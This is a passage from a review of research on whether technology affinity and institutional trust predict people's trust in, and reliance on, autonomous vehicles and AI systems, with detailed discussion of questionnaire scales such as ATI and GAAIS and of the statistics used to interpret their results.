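# Technology affinity and institutional trust as predictors of willingness to rely on autonomous vehicles and AI systems

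## What trust, reliance and technology affinity mean

Research on trust in automation examines why people hand tasks over to machines or refuse to. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, trace its beginnings to the military, aviation, banking and manufacturing. The field has since expanded to autonomous vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI), and so to members of the public. Unlike pilots or plant operators, they have no training in the machine and can often choose not to use it.

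Much of this work tries to predict who will rely on a system, often from their technology affinity or institutional trust. Technology affinity is the tendency to seek out technical systems and engage closely with them. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires such as the nine-item Affinity for Technology Interaction (ATI) scale. Institutional trust is trust in the organisations that make, run or regulate a technology, such as a carmaker, a software company or a road-safety agency. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, someone who builds computers for fun may think that the firms selling them are dishonest.

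### Autonomous vehicles, driver assistance and AI systems

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. At levels 1 and 2, a driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. At level 4, no human has to watch or take over, but the vehicle works only within a limited area or in limited conditions. In this report, "autonomous vehicle" means a vehicle at level 4 or 5. Driverless taxis are level 4.

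A driver who doubts an assistance system can keep both hands on the wheel and correct it, but a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot, so the passenger's trust mainly affects the decision to get in.

People in a number of cities now face that decision in practice. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, served 14 US cities at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and added Las Vegas two weeks later (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). It gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, according to state data described in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The Chinese company Baidu runs fully driverless taxis in Shenzhen and Dubai, and its service covered 30 cities by October according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), though that count appears to include test sites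 such as London and Hong Kong.

AI systems are a looser category that includes chatbots and software that reads medical scans or scores loan applications. Li and colleagues treat AI as a more sophisticated form of automation, and researchers have largely applied the older automation concepts to it on that basis. However, *Trust in AI Revisited* describes these borrowed frameworks as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated for AI.

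### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system or an institution because they expect it to behave well. The idea comes from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman on trust within organisations. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, calls the 1995 definition the most widely accepted. Vulnerability is essential, because a person who could check every output without effort and undo every mistake would not need trust.

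Lee and See prefer to define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Whether trust is defined as an attitude or a willingness affects what a questionnaire measures. Agreeing with the statement "I would be willing to let this car drive me" is trust if trust is a willingness, but closer to an intention if trust is an attitude. Researchers who put similar statements into both their trust scale and their intention scale will find the two strongly related, partly because they have measured the same thing twice.

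Reliance is the act of letting a system drive, make decisions or provide information, as distinct from what a person says about the system. Researchers can observe it directly. Li and colleagues list measures such as how often people follow a system's recommendations, how much of a decision they delegate and how long they take to decide.

Acceptance means approval of a system's use, or a stated intention to use it. Most studies of "acceptance" of autonomous vehicles measure only the intention. For example, in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) had 202 people evaluate eight online examples of driving style, cabin design and interface, without a ride, and measured acceptance by their stated intention.

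People can rely on a system that they neither trust nor accept. A claims handler might think that the AI assistant her employer has built into the office software makes up facts, want it removed, and reread every letter it drafts, but still use it forty times a day because her targets are based on her using it. She would score low on trust and acceptance in a survey, while the software's usage log would show heavy reliance. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but who run out of time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

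### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. Their examples are pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship went off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

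Lee and See add two properties of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between good and bad systems. Someone who trusts a car that fails weekly about as much as one that fails once in ten years has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A passenger whose trust is highly specific might trust a taxi on a dry afternoon but refuse it in a snowstorm.

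Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to turn this idea into a guide for interpreting questionnaire scores. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about payment by face scan, and also asked each person to choose a phrase describing their trust, from "I trust it completely" down to complete distrust. They treat moderate to high trust as healthy and complete trust as a possible warning sign. That is a sensible default, but it rests on a general argument. The studies did not measure how reliable either system was, so we can't tell whether a given level of trust is calibrated.

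The same gap affects any predictor of trust. If people with high technology affinity trust driverless cars more, a trust score cannot show whether they are better informed about the cars or more easily impressed.

### Where the two predictors belong

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which extended Lee and See's work, is a common way of sorting the sources of trust in a machine. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) summarises its three layers. Dispositional trust, or propensity to trust technology, is a person's tendency to trust automation whatever the context or system. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as task difficulty, risk, the person's mood and, in a car, the weather and traffic. Learned trust comes from what a person knows of the particular system. *Adaptive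 trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that it has an initial form, which exists before use, and a dynamic form, which changes during use.

A woman ordering a driverless taxi may be generally inclined to trust machines, which is dispositional trust. Twenty trouble-free rides with the company have built her learned trust. Tonight she hesitates because the icy road lowers her situational trust.

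Technology affinity belongs with the dispositional layer because people bring it to every device they encounter. It is an interest in technical systems rather than a kind of trust, and it can raise or lower trust. An enthusiast, for example, may read the crash reports that other people skip. Faith in technology is closer to trust. *Remotely seeing is believing* reports that recent work by Razin and Feigh found it to be a key belief behind people's expectations of new technologies.

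*More Than a Feeling* cites several studies in which people with a higher propensity to trust automation also placed more trust in a specific system, both before and during use. But a trusting disposition need not make people careless. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that high-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though this needs testing.

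Institutional trust is harder to classify. Before a first ride, a person knows a driverless taxi only through news, hearsay and its brand. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* describes trust at this stage as a product of disposition and indirect experience, including information from other people, and *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* likewise counts a system's reputation as a source of learned trust. On this reading, trust in the company that runs the car, or in the agency that licensed it, contributes to initial learned trust. It might do so through trust transfer, in which trust in a familiar company extends to its new product, or through structural assurance, the belief that laws, certification or technical safeguards make a technology safe to use.

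General confidence in business or government is more like a disposition, which people form long before they hear of a particular car. So a survey question about "technology companies" and one about Waymo may measure different kinds of trust, even though researchers would file both under institutional trust. Lee and See note that in research on trust between people, general and specific trust do not seem to be reliably related, which is a reason to keep the two questions separate.

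Lee and See also draw on research into personal relationships to argue that a person's predisposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on. If that holds for machines, general attitudes should predict willingness to rely on driverless cars best among people who have never ridden in one, and less well among people who ride in one every week.

### The chain that most studies assume

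Most studies in this area use a similar model of how attitudes lead to behaviour. General attitudes, such as affinity and institutional trust, shape a person's risk and benefit perceptions, which are beliefs about the harm and good a particular technology will do. Those perceptions shape trust in the technology, which shapes the intention to use it, which in turn shapes reliance. For example, a man who enjoys new technology might expect driverless taxis to crash less often than human drivers and to let him read on the way to work. He is therefore willing to trust them with his safety, so he tells a survey that he would ride in one, and the following week he books one.

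*Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the early steps towards reliance, in which individual differences and prior knowledge shape the risks and benefits that people see in autonomous vehicles, and these perceptions influence trust. For the later steps, Lee and See draw on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs form attitudes, attitudes form intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

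This order is plausible but often weakly supported, because many studies measure everything in a single questionnaire on a single day. A person who already trusts a carmaker may therefore rate its cars as less dangerous, so that trust affects perceived risk rather than the reverse. Data from one survey often fit both versions equally well. Pan and colleagues ran alternative analyses but could not establish whether trust came before or after perceived behavioural control, which is a person's sense that they are able to use the vehicle. They also found that people who saw the designs as more typical of their style had a stronger intention to use the vehicle but no more trust in it, so intention can rise without trust rising first.

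The final link, from a disposition to trust to actual behaviour, is the least certain. Beltrão and colleagues note that researchers still do not know how strong it is. Behaviour also depends on price, habit and whether a driverless taxi operates nearby.

### How to read the numbers

Researchers put a number on each link in the chain, usually one of three kinds.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores move together across a group of people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. To calculate it, a researcher measures how far each person's two scores are above or below the group averages, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average), multiplies the two distances for each person, and averages the products. Suppose technology affinity and trust in driverless cars correlate at *r* = 0.30.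 If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the upper half on affinity will also be in the upper half on trust, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The tendency is real but has many exceptions, and the correlation does not show which attitude causes which.

A standardised path coefficient describes one arrow in a model with several. It is the average difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on a predictor but are equal on the outcome's other predictors. Suppose affinity correlates at 0.30 with the intention to ride and at 0.40 with trust, and trust correlates at 0.60 with the intention. In a model where affinity and trust both point to intention, the coefficient is 0.57 for trust and 0.07 for affinity. The remaining 0.23 of affinity's correlation with intention runs through trust (0.40 ×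 0.57). A small coefficient beside a large one may therefore mean that the weaker predictor acts earlier in the chain.

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If people who have ridden in a driverless taxi average 3.6 on a five-point trust scale, people who have not average 3.2, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then *d* is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If the scores are also bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rider would be more trusting than a randomly chosen non-rider about 64 times in 100. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large values of *d*, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the correlation *r*.

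## How affinity for technology is measured

Psychologists measure technology affinity by asking people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they enjoy trying out new devices, and averaging the answers. Researchers cannot infer affinity from what people do with machines, because a warehouse worker may use a scanner for eight hours a day and dislike it. Some questionnaires with "affinity" in their name also cover skill, or the belief that technology does good, so two studies that both report an effect of affinity on trust may have measured different things.

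### The nine statements of the ATI scale

Franke, Attig and Wessel (2018) introduced the Affinity for Technology Interaction (ATI) scale in *A Personal Resource for Technology Interaction*, and many researchers have since adopted it. They regard affinity as a resource that helps people cope with everyday devices.

*Sounds Good?* (2024), a study of a phone app for swapping contact details, includes the full questionnaire. Its instructions define "technical systems" as apps and other software, as well as whole digital devices such as a phone, a computer, a television or a car's navigation system. People answer on a six-point scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 6 ("completely agree"). The scale has no middle option, so everyone has to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing.

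Items 3, 6 and 8 are worded in the opposite direction from the rest, so agreeing with them indicates low affinity. This mix helps to identify people who tick "agree" for every item. Before averaging, the researcher reverses these three answers by subtracting each from 7. The table below contains paraphrased statements and the scores of an invented respondent, a nurse who likes setting up her own smart-home devices.

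| Item | Statement, in paraphrase | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I like going deeply into technical systems | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | I like trying out what a new system can do | 5 | 5 |
| 3 (reversed) | I mostly use technical systems because I must | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | When I get a new system, I test it thoroughly | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | I enjoy the time it takes to get to know a new system | 5 | 5 |
| 6 (reversed) | If a system works, I don't mind how or why | 2 | 5 |
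| 7 | I try to find out exactly how a system works | 4 | 4 |
| 8 (reversed) | Knowing the basic functions is enough for me | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | I try to get everything I can out of a system | 5 | 5 |

Her scores add up to 42, which gives a mean of 4.67. If the researcher forgot to reverse the three items, the total would be 35 and the mean 3.89. That error would make her look average instead of enthusiastic. *A multi-method psychometric assessment of the affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale* (Lezhnina and Kismihók, 2020) lists average answers from 240 US respondents, which give an overall mean of 3.91.

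Franke and colleagues base affinity on need for cognition, a long-established psychological trait defined as the tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking that takes effort. The nine statements are therefore about exploring and understanding devices rather than owning or admiring them. Someone who buys every new phone but uses it only for messages would score low. None of the statements is about whether technology is safe or useful to society, or whether its makers are honest.

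### How well the scale holds up

Franke and colleagues tested the scale in several studies with more than 1,500 people in total. Scores had moderate to high positive correlations with enthusiasm for technology, need for cognition and "geekism", a measure of how absorbed people become in technical devices. They also correlated this strongly with how much people used technical systems and how successful people said they were at solving technical problems and learning new systems. Correlations with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) were weak at most, so the scale measures more than general personality.

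A questionnaire must also be reliable, meaning that its items correlate strongly enough for the total to reflect something they share rather than noise in each answer. The usual estimates of reliability are Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega, which normally fall between 0 and 1. Alpha for the ATI scale ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 across the original studies, according to *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, the plan for a trial that uses the scale. Lezhnina and Kismihók reanalysed one of the original datasets, from US workers on the online task market MTurk, and found an omega of 0.90.

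A reliability of 0.90 means that about a tenth of the variance in scores is measurement error. If the standard deviation of scores is one point, the typical error in one person's score is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32 points, and the nurse's true score probably lies between 4.0 and 5.3. This is precise enough to distinguish her from someone with no interest in devices, but not from a colleague who scores 4.4.

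Lezhnina and Kismihók also checked whether the ATI scale measures one thing. When they clustered the dataset's questionnaires by similarity, the ATI scale grouped with geekism and interest in technology, while the Big Five formed a separate cluster. Within the scale, one factor accounted for 55% of the variation in answers, and every method they used to estimate the number of factors gave one.

Item 3, about using technology because one has to, was the exception. Its loading (its correlation with the underlying factor) was only 0.28, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the other eight items. The square of a loading is the share of an item's variation that the factor explains, which was about 8% for item 3 and between 46% and 72% for the others. Without item 3, omega rose slightly to 0.92. Franke and colleagues had already suspected that the item distinguishes poorly between keen and reluctant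 users. One likely reason is that enthusiasts often take technical jobs. A software tester who loves gadgets may truthfully agree that she deals with technical systems mostly because she has to, which lowers her score.

The scale did worse in a confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter test that compares the actual correlations between answers with those implied by a model fixed in advance. Here the model assumed that one trait accounts for everything the nine answers have in common. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the match from 0 to 1. Lezhnina and Kismihók took 0.95 as the mark of a good fit, and the ATI scale reached 0.84. A second index, the RMSEA, should be 0.08 or less but was 0.19. Neither dropping item 3 nor adjusting the model further brought the fit up to standard.

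Lezhnina and Kismihók attribute the poor fit to answers that did not follow the bell-shaped pattern the method assumes. That may be part of the cause, but a poor fit can also arise when some statements have more in common with each other than the trait explains. Items 6 and 7, for instance, are nearly opposite in meaning. Either way, one trait dominates the answers, so the nine-item mean is still a reasonable way to rank people on that trait. Lezhnina and Kismihók recommend the scale for research but want a larger sample before anyone deletes item 3.

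### Short and translated versions

*ATI-S* (Wessel, Attig and Franke, 2019), by three of the same researchers, introduced a four-item version of the scale, also called the ATI-S, for user studies. Volunteers for these studies probably like technology more than a product's intended users do, so a company that tests only on volunteers may overlook important groups of customers. Researchers can use the short scale to detect this difference even when participants have little time.

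The same bias matters for research on trust. Suppose affinity and trust in driverless cars correlate at 0.30 among the public, but volunteers for a study differ only 60% as much in affinity as the public. If a given increase in affinity still goes with the same increase in trust, the correlation among the volunteers will be about 0.19.

Shortening a scale makes it less reliable. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if nine items reach a reliability of 0.90, four items of equal quality should reach about 0.80. Wessel and colleagues recommend the short form only when there is no time for the full scale, and consider it sufficiently reliable for that case.

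Translating the scale causes further problems. It began in German and English and now exists in at least ten other languages, but researchers had statistically tested only three of those versions by the time of *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the Chinese Adaption* (2025). For that study, BMW researchers gave a Chinese translation to 102 people in Beijing, 52 in a driving-simulator study and 50 in focus groups. The one-trait model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.672, and a two-factor model fitted better, with a CFI of 0.926. One factor held the six positively worded items, and the other held items 3, 6 and 8.

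The BMW researchers offer two explanations. Chinese respondents may distinguish active engagement with technology from a more passive interest in it, or the reversed wording itself may have produced the split, since people find reversed statements harder to read and answer them less consistently. The second explanation seems more likely because the factors divide the items exactly by whether their wording is reversed. Being satisfied with a system's basic functions (item 8) is also close to the opposite of using everything it offers (item 9), so both items should belong to the same dimension. But a sample of 102 people is too small to confirm which explanation is right.

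A Korean translation showed a similar split, with items 6 and 8 standing apart. In English, both items begin with "It is enough for me", which in Korean can suggest that the speaker has already worked hard and need not try any more. The Finnish and Persian versions each formed a single scale, although the Finnish one showed slight signs of the same grouping.

This makes it risky to compare average affinity across countries. If people in one country agree with the three reversed statements one point more strongly because of how a phrase sounds in their language, their mean falls by a third of a point, even though they like technology just as much. Comparisons within one country are safer because everyone there responds to the same wording.

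### Enjoying, mastering, approving and trusting

The older questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that they combine attitudes that can point in different directions. At least four are involved:

- **Enjoyment:** a teenager loves new apps and installs several a week, but keeps locking herself out of her accounts.
- **Competence:** a network engineer can fix almost any router, and wants nothing to do with gadgets when he gets home.
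- **Approval:** a hospital manager finds software dull, but thinks that AI systems for reading scans are good for patients.
- **Trust:** a retired man knows nothing about computers and has no opinion on them, but would let a driverless taxi take him across town.

The ATI scale measures how much people enjoy exploring how systems work. Lezhnina and Kismihók criticise an earlier scale, published by Edison and Geissler in 2003, for confusing affinity with skill. Edison and Geissler define affinity as positive feeling towards technology, but one of their statements is about knowing how to deal with malfunctions. On such a scale, someone who likes technology but can't fix it and someone who can fix it but doesn't like it could both get middling scores.

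The TA-EG, a German questionnaire that Karrer and colleagues published in 2009, has 19 items covering four factors: enthusiasm, competence, and the positive and negative consequences of technology. Averaging the four factor scores loses most of the information they give separately. For example, someone who scores 5 out of 5 for both enthusiasm and competence, but thinks that technology does great harm and no good, scores 1 for positive consequences and, after reverse-scoring, 1 for negative consequences. Their average is 3, the same as for a person who answers 3 to everything.

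The 12-item English version, the *Affinity for Technology Questionnaire* (2024), also defines electronic devices in a way that is awkward for research on cars. Its instructions include new systems in cars, such as navigation, along with ticket machines and smartwatches, but exclude vehicles and their engines, lawn mowers and toasters. A driverless car is both a vehicle and an electronic system, so respondents have to decide for themselves whether it counts.

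The Technology Readiness Index comes from marketing research. A. Parasuraman (not the Parasuraman of the complacency experiment described earlier) published it in 2000 to measure how ready customers are to adopt new technology. The first version had 36 statements, and he and Charles Colby cut it to 16 in 2015. Being optimistic about technology and enjoying being first to try it raise a person's score, while discomfort and insecurity lower it.

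The index suits its purpose of predicting whether a bank's customers will use its app. It is less well suited to research on trust, because the insecurity statements cover distrust of technology and doubts about whether it works. If a researcher uses the full index to predict trust in driverless cars, the predictor already includes a measure of trust. Reporting the four parts separately avoids this problem.

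### Scales of attitude to AI

Questionnaires about attitudes to AI measure approval. General models of technology acceptance are an alternative, but they concentrate on whether people find a tool useful and easy to use. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, which tests a Chinese version of an AI attitude questionnaire, argues that this focus leaves out emotional reactions, ethical worries and beliefs about AI as a disruptive force.

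Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), from 2020, has 12 positive and 8 negative statements. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* gives as examples the positive statement that AI can create economic opportunities for the country and the negative statement that AI is used to spy on people. Schepman and Rodway advise against adding the positive and negative scores into one total. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* reports that their first test had only 100 respondents, with alphas of 0.88 for the positive statements and 0.83 for the negative.

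Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) ran a much larger test in Japan, surveying 3,689 people online for *GAAIS-J*. They dropped one negative statement, that organisations use AI unethically, because its loading was only 0.17. They suggest that people answer it based on how much they trust institutions rather than what they think of AI. If so, other statements may have the same flaw, such as the one about spying, since any spying would be done by a government or a company. In a study that compares GAAIS scores with institutional trust, the scores may therefore partly reflect institutional trust as well.

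Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, argue that acceptance and fear of AI are opposite ends of one spectrum rather than two separate attitudes. They criticise other scales for covering only negative attitudes or for having as many as 21 items. Their own questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, has 12 statements about what people think, feel and would do about AI, with two positive and two negative statements for each of these three aspects.

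Among 490 US respondents, the ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.93. When 150 German students answered it twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80, so it seems to measure something fairly stable. Scores were almost unrelated to the wish to look good (0.04). But a one-factor model reached a CFI of only 0.85, close to the figure for the ATI scale. Adding a second factor for negatively worded statements raised the CFI to 0.98. The general attitude accounted for about 79% of the variation that the items shared, and the wording factor accounted for the rest.

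Stein and colleagues can cite this result against using two scores. The GAAIS puts all its positive statements in one half and all its negative ones in the other, so part of the apparent difference between positive and negative attitudes could be a reaction to the wording. However, the Japanese data suggest that the difference is partly real. Positive attitudes correlated at 0.31 with how often people used generative AI, while the correlation for negative attitudes was only 0.09 in absolute value. If the two halves measured one attitude and differed only in phrasing, these correlations should be closer in size. People can hold both attitudes at once. For example, a translator might use a chatbot daily and fear that it will take her job. A combined score would place her in the middle of the scale, along with someone who has never thought about AI.

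Other scales are much shorter. The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale has five statements about acceptance or fear of AI, including one that AI will destroy humankind. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME* reports reliabilities (alphas) of only 0.65 and 0.66 for the scale's two parts in a German sample. Low reliability weakens the correlations that researchers find with a scale, so a poorly measured attitude can look like a weaker predictor than it is. The expected correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If fear of AI and trust in driverless cars truly correlate at 0.50 in size, and the trust scale has a reliability of 0.90, a researcher would find a correlation of about 0.39 with a fear scale whose reliability is 0.66, and about 0.45 with one at 0.90.

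Grassini's AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4), published in 2023, has four statements that respondents rate on a ten-point scale. They cover whether AI will improve the respondent's life and work, whether the respondent will use it, and whether it is good for humanity. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants both the AIAS-4 and the ATI scale, and treated the two as separate influences on how people rate relationship advice from humans and from a language model.

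Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* started with five statements and dropped one about AI as a threat. The remaining four are all favourable to AI, so the scale cannot distinguish people who think AI is useful and harmless from people who think it is useful and dangerous. The statement about future use also overlaps with acceptance, so the scale will predict intentions to use AI partly because it already asks about them. Researchers also use the abbreviation AIAS for an AI Anxiety Scale, on which a high score means the opposite, so the abbreviation alone does not identify which scale a study used.

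### Scales of propensity to trust

Questionnaires on propensity to trust technology measure the trait closest to the outcome that most studies want to predict. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues used one in 2013 with six statements about machines in general, for example that the respondent finds it easy to trust machines to do their job. It is short and covers only trust, but "machines" is vague, so one respondent may think of a dishwasher and another of a military drone.

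The Human-Computer Trust Scale is more elaborate. Beltrão and colleagues, whose guide to interpreting its scores came up earlier, use a version with nine statements on four topics:

- the system's competence;
- its benevolence, meaning that it seems to act in the user's interest;
- its perceived risk;
- structural assurance.

Alpha was 0.81 in their survey about police facial recognition and 0.86 in the one about payment by face scan.

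Beltrão and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of propensity to trust. But their respondents watched a short video about one particular system and then rated that system, so the score partly measures trust in police facial recognition or in payment by face scan. They accept that scores depend on the context and warn against comparing them across studies. This is a serious limit for measuring a general propensity to trust, which should not change because the video was about shops instead of the police.

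The total score also includes perceived risk and structural assurance, which other researchers treat as causes of trust. If a study uses this total to measure trust and then finds that risk or regulation predicts trust, the result is partly due to overlap between the measures.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it mainly measures | Length | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATI scale | Enjoyment of exploring technical systems | 9 items | Item 3 is weak, the one-trait model fits poorly, and the Chinese and Korean versions split in two |
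| ATI-S | The same | 4 items | Less reliable, and meant only for studies with little time |
| Edison and Geissler's scale | Enjoyment, with some competence | 10 items | The definition is about feeling, but some items are about skill |
| TA-EG | Enthusiasm, competence and approval | 19 items, or 12 in English | An overall average hides opposite attitudes, and the English instructions exclude vehicles |
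| Technology Readiness Index | Optimism, liking for novelty, discomfort and insecurity | 36 items, later 16 | Insecurity includes distrust |
| Merritt and colleagues' scale | General trust in machines | 6 items | "Machines" is vague |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale | Trust in a system that the researcher has described | 9 items | Scores depend on the system, and risk and structural assurance are part of the total |
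| GAAIS | Approval of AI and worry about it, scored separately | 20 items | Some items may reflect trust in institutions |
| ATAI | Acceptance and fear of AI | 5 items | Low reliability |
| ATTARI-12 | Approval of AI, as a single score | 12 items | Negative wording affects answers, and one score hides mixed feelings |
| AIAS-4 | Approval of AI | 4 items | Has no negative items, and one item is about intended use |

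### How far the four attitudes overlap

The four attitudes are distinct, but some are more closely related than others. Enjoyment and competence are fairly closely related, since people with high ATI scores tend to report success with technical problems. Approval and trust are also related. In the Japanese survey, positive attitudes to AI correlated at 0.62 with trust in it, so the two shared about 38% of their variance.

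Enjoyment of technology and trust in a system seem to be much less closely related. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a six-item questionnaire on how well an AI system's values seem to match the user's. Scores correlated at 0.73 with trust in the system but at only 0.16 with general technology affinity. People also gave higher scores to systems designed to be well aligned, by 0.62 standard deviations in a driving scenario and 0.81 in a travel agent scenario. Their answers therefore reflected how the system behaved and depended little on how much they liked technology in general.

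This evidence is indirect, because perceived value alignment is not trust, and the correlation between affinity and trust could be higher than 0.16. But it gives a reason to expect that an approval scale will usually predict trust better than the ATI scale does. Part of that advantage would come from overlap between the approval statements and trust, since believing that AI will improve one's life is already close to expecting it to behave well. Liking to find out how a navigation system works is much less similar to trust, so any link between the ATI scale and trust in a driverless car is less likely to come from both measures covering the same belief.

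## Whether people drawn to technology trust autonomous vehicles and AI more

Several studies of automated driving report more trust among people with higher technology affinity. With AI systems, the link is weak or missing, and a person's general propensity to trust technology predicts trust more consistently than affinity does.

### Studies of automated driving

Researchers usually expect technology enthusiasts to trust self-driving cars more. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), for example, cites three earlier studies in support.

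Kraus and colleagues proposed a model of how the link might arise, in which personality traits form three layers. The deepest layer contains broad traits such as extraversion, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The middle layer contains affinity for technology and trust in other people. The layer nearest to trust in the vehicle contains propensity to trust automation and how acceptable people find automated driving before they try it.

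The review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reports that more neurotic people had less affinity for technology, and that people with more affinity trusted automated driving more. Extraverted and agreeable people trusted other people more, and those who trusted other people more also trusted the car more. Neuroticism probably has only a small effect on trust through affinity, because the effects of the two steps are multiplied together.

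The model fitted well in two independent samples and explained much of the variation in trust. But some of that probably comes from the layer of predictors closest to trust, whose measures overlap with trust. Affinity's own contribution is therefore smaller than the model's overall results suggest.

Mosaferchi, Califano and Naddeo (2023), in *How Personality, Demographics, and Technology Affinity Affect Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the link between technology affinity and trust with a real ride. They gave the ATI scale to 19 engineering students, two of them women, and drove them one at a time around the University of Salerno's campus for ten minutes. The car had level 2 automation: it could hold its speed and path but could not detect obstacles. The researchers argue that it felt like level 4 to the passenger because it followed a pre-recorded route. Afterwards the students rated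 their trust on a 12-item scale, averaging 4.25 out of 7. Students with higher affinity trusted the car significantly more.

The paper gives no coefficient, but its sample of 19 people implies a minimum of about 0.46. A smaller correlation would not be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce it at least 5% of the time. If the true correlation were 0.20, only about one study in eight of this size would detect it, and each of those would report more than twice the true value. The paper's abstract says that nervous people trusted the car less, but its results section says that people high in neuroticism trusted it more. The car's programmer also rode along in case of danger, so the students may partly have been rating their trust in the programmer.

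Nair and Bhat's *Sharing the Road with Autonomous Vehicles* used a much larger sample, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,341 US adults from May 2017, when hardly anyone had been in a driverless car. Its "tech-savviness" variable measures technology use rather than affinity, combining how often people used computers and the internet with whether they used a laptop, a tablet or e-reader, and a voice assistant such as Siri.

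Tech-savviness had no direct effect on whether people wanted to ride in a driverless vehicle, and it very slightly lowered how safe they felt sharing the road with one. The coefficient was −0.107, on an underlying scale where the answer "somewhat safe" alone covers 2.8 units. Nair and Bhat suggest that tech-savvy people feel less safe because they are more aware of the technical challenges.

However, these results compare people who are equally enthusiastic and equally anxious about driverless cars. In the same model, tech-savvy people tended to be more enthusiastic (a correlation of 0.30) and less anxious (−0.26) than others of the same age, gender, education, employment and income. Each unit of enthusiasm raised felt safety by 1.32, and each unit of anxiety lowered it by 0.83. One extra unit of tech-savviness therefore goes with a gain in felt safety of about 0.39 through enthusiasm and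 0.21 through lower anxiety, minus the direct loss of 0.11, for a total of about +0.5. The same calculation for wanting to ride gives about +0.8. On balance, then, tech-savvy people were more favourable to driverless cars, despite the negative coefficient.

### Studies of AI systems

The clearest test with an AI system found no link between technology affinity and trust. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 sets of skin images from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each judgement, they saw an AI system's rating and could revise their own. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate, but not which of its ratings were wrong. They then rated their trust in the system and completed the ATI scale.

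Dermatologists who scored one point higher on the six-point ATI scale trusted the system 0.055 points more, on average, on a five-point scale. If affinity had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 40% of such studies (*P* = 0.40). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.18. Even at the upper end of that interval, a dermatologist who scored two points above a colleague would trust the system only about 0.4 points more, so the study rules out a large effect of affinity among these doctors but not a small one.

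Affinity also had no detectable effect on how far the dermatologists moved towards the system's rating. Need for cognition, the trait on which the ATI scale is based, and the dermatologists' belief in their own ability to master technology had no detectable effect either.

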